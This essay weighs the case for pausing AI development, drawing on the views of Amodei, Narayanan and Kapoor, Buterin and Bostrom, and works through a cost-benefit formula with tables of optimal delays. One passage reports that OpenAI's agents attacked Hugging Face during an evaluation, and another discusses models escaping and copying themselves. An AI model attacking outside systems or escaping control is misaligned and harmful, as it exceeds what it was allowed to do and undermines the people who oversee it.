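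His administration has since asked for some precautions. On 3 December, officials and the companies that signed the voluntary White House accord set deadlines for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January.

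Staying ahead makes AI safer only if the lead is long enough. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion piece, argues that even the first laboratory with a fully self-improving model might lead by only a month or two, because competitors would follow quickly and can hire each other's staff. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up if America stopped. Even a year would cover only the shorter end of the time Amodei wants.

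The leader also has to use its time for safety while competitors are close behind. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that companies will restrain themselves, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Amodei's Race to the Top works best if Anthropic leads, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If every careful company joins the frontier because it expects powerful AI to come anyway, powerful AI will come sooner.

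Voters may not support a race either. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) cited a poll in which 73 percent of Americans said technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society. One executive NDTV interviewed still expected data centres under construction to keep model upgrades on track through 2028.

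### Treating AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is "normal" in the sense of being comparable to electricity or the internet. They therefore expect it to transform society, but they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) divides that transformation into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users try them, and finally organisations rebuild their work around them. The last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

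Unreliability also slows AI adoption. Narayanan's team tested models that three companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70 percent accuracy always succeeds at the same 70 percent of tasks, a business can use it for those tasks. If it might instead fail at any task 30 percent of the time, it is of little use without supervision.

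Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but denies that it automatically leads to humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. AI does best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, so a system that improves itself might become faster and cheaper without becoming more creative. Even a superintelligence that designed a new drug would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

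The evidence on whether AI can do AI research is mixed. An August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Amodei says progress has become drastically faster since the summer because AI is helping to build its successors. Both could be right, because METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled concerned well-specified tasks.

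On this view, governments should regulate how people use AI. Narayanan thinks letting AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were aligned, so society should refuse to deploy them that way. He also rejects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, because he doesn't expect that reaching any milestone first would secure the economic rewards.

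But slow adoption does not protect people from harm that doesn't require adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any business had reorganised its work around them. Narayanan partly answers this in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, saying that safety should not rely on models being unable to escape and copy themselves. He thinks many proposed safety measures make the world more fragile. A country that relied entirely on keeping dangerous models from existing would have little protection if one appeared.

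Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement makes future impacts very different from past ones. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the original essay one of the best he has seen about AI, but asks what happens if it is wrong. Regulators who waited for proof of a sudden jump might have only weeks to respond. So someone who mostly agrees with Narayanan can still want governments to prepare an off switch.

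### Making society resilient

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) calls this d/acc, for decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration. According to a summary of his talk, *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), its fields include computer security, defence against disease, physical resilience and "public epistemics", meaning tools that help people work out what is true.

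Cleaner indoor air is a good example of resilience. It would protect people against an engineered virus, and if nobody ever released one, it would still prevent colds. A country can clean its indoor air without asking China to do the same. Little of the effort put into resilience would be wasted if the fears about AI prove exaggerated, and it would still be useful after a pause had collapsed.

Fist and colleagues recommend technologies for withstanding and recovering from AI-driven disruption, as well as a longer American lead over China. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which is meant to keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

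Defences have to improve faster than the number of attacks grows for the overall risk to fall. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a catastrophic attack, each with a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 percent. If better defences cut each group's chance to 0.1 percent, but cheaper AI raises the number of attempts to 200, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 18 percent.

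Fist and colleagues report that AI's cybersecurity capabilities are doubling every five months. At that rate, they grow about 28-fold in the two years a hospital might take to replace its old software. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, but a repair protects only the organisations that install it. If organisations adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan expects, many will also be slow to adopt defences, and attackers don't have to wait for them.

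It is also unclear what would protect people from a system far more capable than they are. Buterin himself has suggested having a way to pause in an emergency by cutting the world's computing capacity by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two, according to Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site. Devices would need authorisation to run, and nobody could authorise one without authorising all of them, so no country could exempt itself. Somebody would have to build that system into the hardware well before the emergency.

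### The harm a pause could do

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Waiting for a safer operation makes sense only if the patient is likely to live long enough to have it.

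As with the draft treaty, a short pause would lose few of these benefits, far fewer than a long halt would. If Narayanan is right that the main barriers are reliability, regulation and how organisations work, a short pause would lose especially little, because people could spend it making better use of the models they have.

Bostrom also worries that a strong global regime enforcing the pause could become totalitarian, or make the pause permanent because nobody could develop AI anywhere else. Officials who meant to resume development might keep postponing the date because they never felt ready. An expiry date would help, but it would also give each government a chance to leave at each renewal. Going ahead can also concentrate power if one company or government ends up controlling superintelligence.

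A pause might help the least careful developers by driving work into secret projects or less cooperative countries. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security would move AI into the military, where the public could see less of it. Verification would address much of this problem if it covered military laboratories, but governments are least likely to admit foreign inspectors there. Careless developers also gain by cutting corners when there is no pause, so these risks are mainly a reason to prefer a well-enforced pause to a weak one.

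Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good argument against pausing in 2023, but it supports pausing now, because researchers would still have today's models and more time to study them.

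Bostrom would rather pause later because he expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built AGI, when they can test the real system and use it to help with the work. He advises moving quickly to that point and then being ready to stop for a few months or years before full deployment. This would be difficult because people would have to recognise the moment and rivals would have to stop almost at once. Since leads over rivals are short and inspections take years to set up, preparations for a late pause have to start early.

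An early pause could also lead the public to refuse a later one when it was needed. If nothing bad happened, people might decide the first pause had been pointless.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose each year of delay costs a benefit *B*, and a delay of *T* years lowers the chance of losing something worth *V* by *d*. The delay is worthwhile if

*d* × *V* > *T* × *B*.

If *V* is worth 100 years of the benefit, a five-year pause has to lower the risk by more than five percentage points. The table shows how large the reduction must be in other cases:

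| Value at stake (*V*) | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years of the benefit | 2 points | 10 points | 40 points |
| 100 years | 1 point | 5 points | 20 points |
| 1,000 years | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 2 points |

Suppose two people both set *V* at 100 years of the benefit. One thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent, so removing all of it would justify a pause of at most two years. The other thinks the risk is 50 percent and that a pause would halve it, which would justify a pause of up to 25 years. A third person might agree with the first about the risk but set *V* at 1,000 years because they also count future generations, so removing the risk would justify a pause of up to 20 years.

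The reduction *d* also depends on whether the pause works. Suppose a five-year pause has a 60 percent chance of holding and lowering the risk by 10 percentage points, and a 40 percent chance of breaking down and raising it by 5. On average, it lowers the risk by 4 points. If *V* is 100 years of the benefit, that reduction is worth four years of the benefit, which isn't enough to justify a five-year delay. But if a failed pause lasts only two years, the average delay is 3.8 years and the pause is just worthwhile.

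People can therefore oppose a pause for different reasons. Narayanan sees less danger for a pause to prevent. Amodei thinks the danger is serious but doubts that a pause would work, so a reliable way to check on China should matter a lot to him. It would matter much less to Narayanan, who would first need evidence of a sudden jump.

The first year of a delay may also reduce the risk more than the tenth. Bostrom allows for this in a model that counts only the expected lifespans of people now alive. The best delay in years is

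*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if developers launch superintelligence today, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after a successful launch. Bostrom sets these at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, which correspond to average remaining lives of 40 and 1,400 years. His formula gives these delays:

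| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With a 50 percent risk, the best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. Waiting gains little if safety hardly improves, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast.

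These delays are probably too short, because the model assumes that 1 in 40 people die every year. That rate gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the near future. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the model's rate. At the lower rate, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

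If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, Bostrom's assumptions favour launching unless the chance that everybody dies is above about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth slightly more than 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

Bostrom says the 97 percent can also stand for the expected share of people who die. By the same calculation, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject that, so average lifespan can't be all that matters. Bostrom acknowledges that counting possible future generations could justify much longer delays, and he does not treat the model as a policy recommendation. Häggström still thinks the paper mostly favours rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent.

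The answer also depends on a person's age and health. Someone who is old or seriously ill has less time to wait, so they may reasonably accept a larger risk than someone young and healthy. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to choose a shorter delay.

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument is a good reason to distrust any precise value of *d*. But a government that goes ahead because it distrusts the estimates is still acting as if a delay would do more harm than it prevented.
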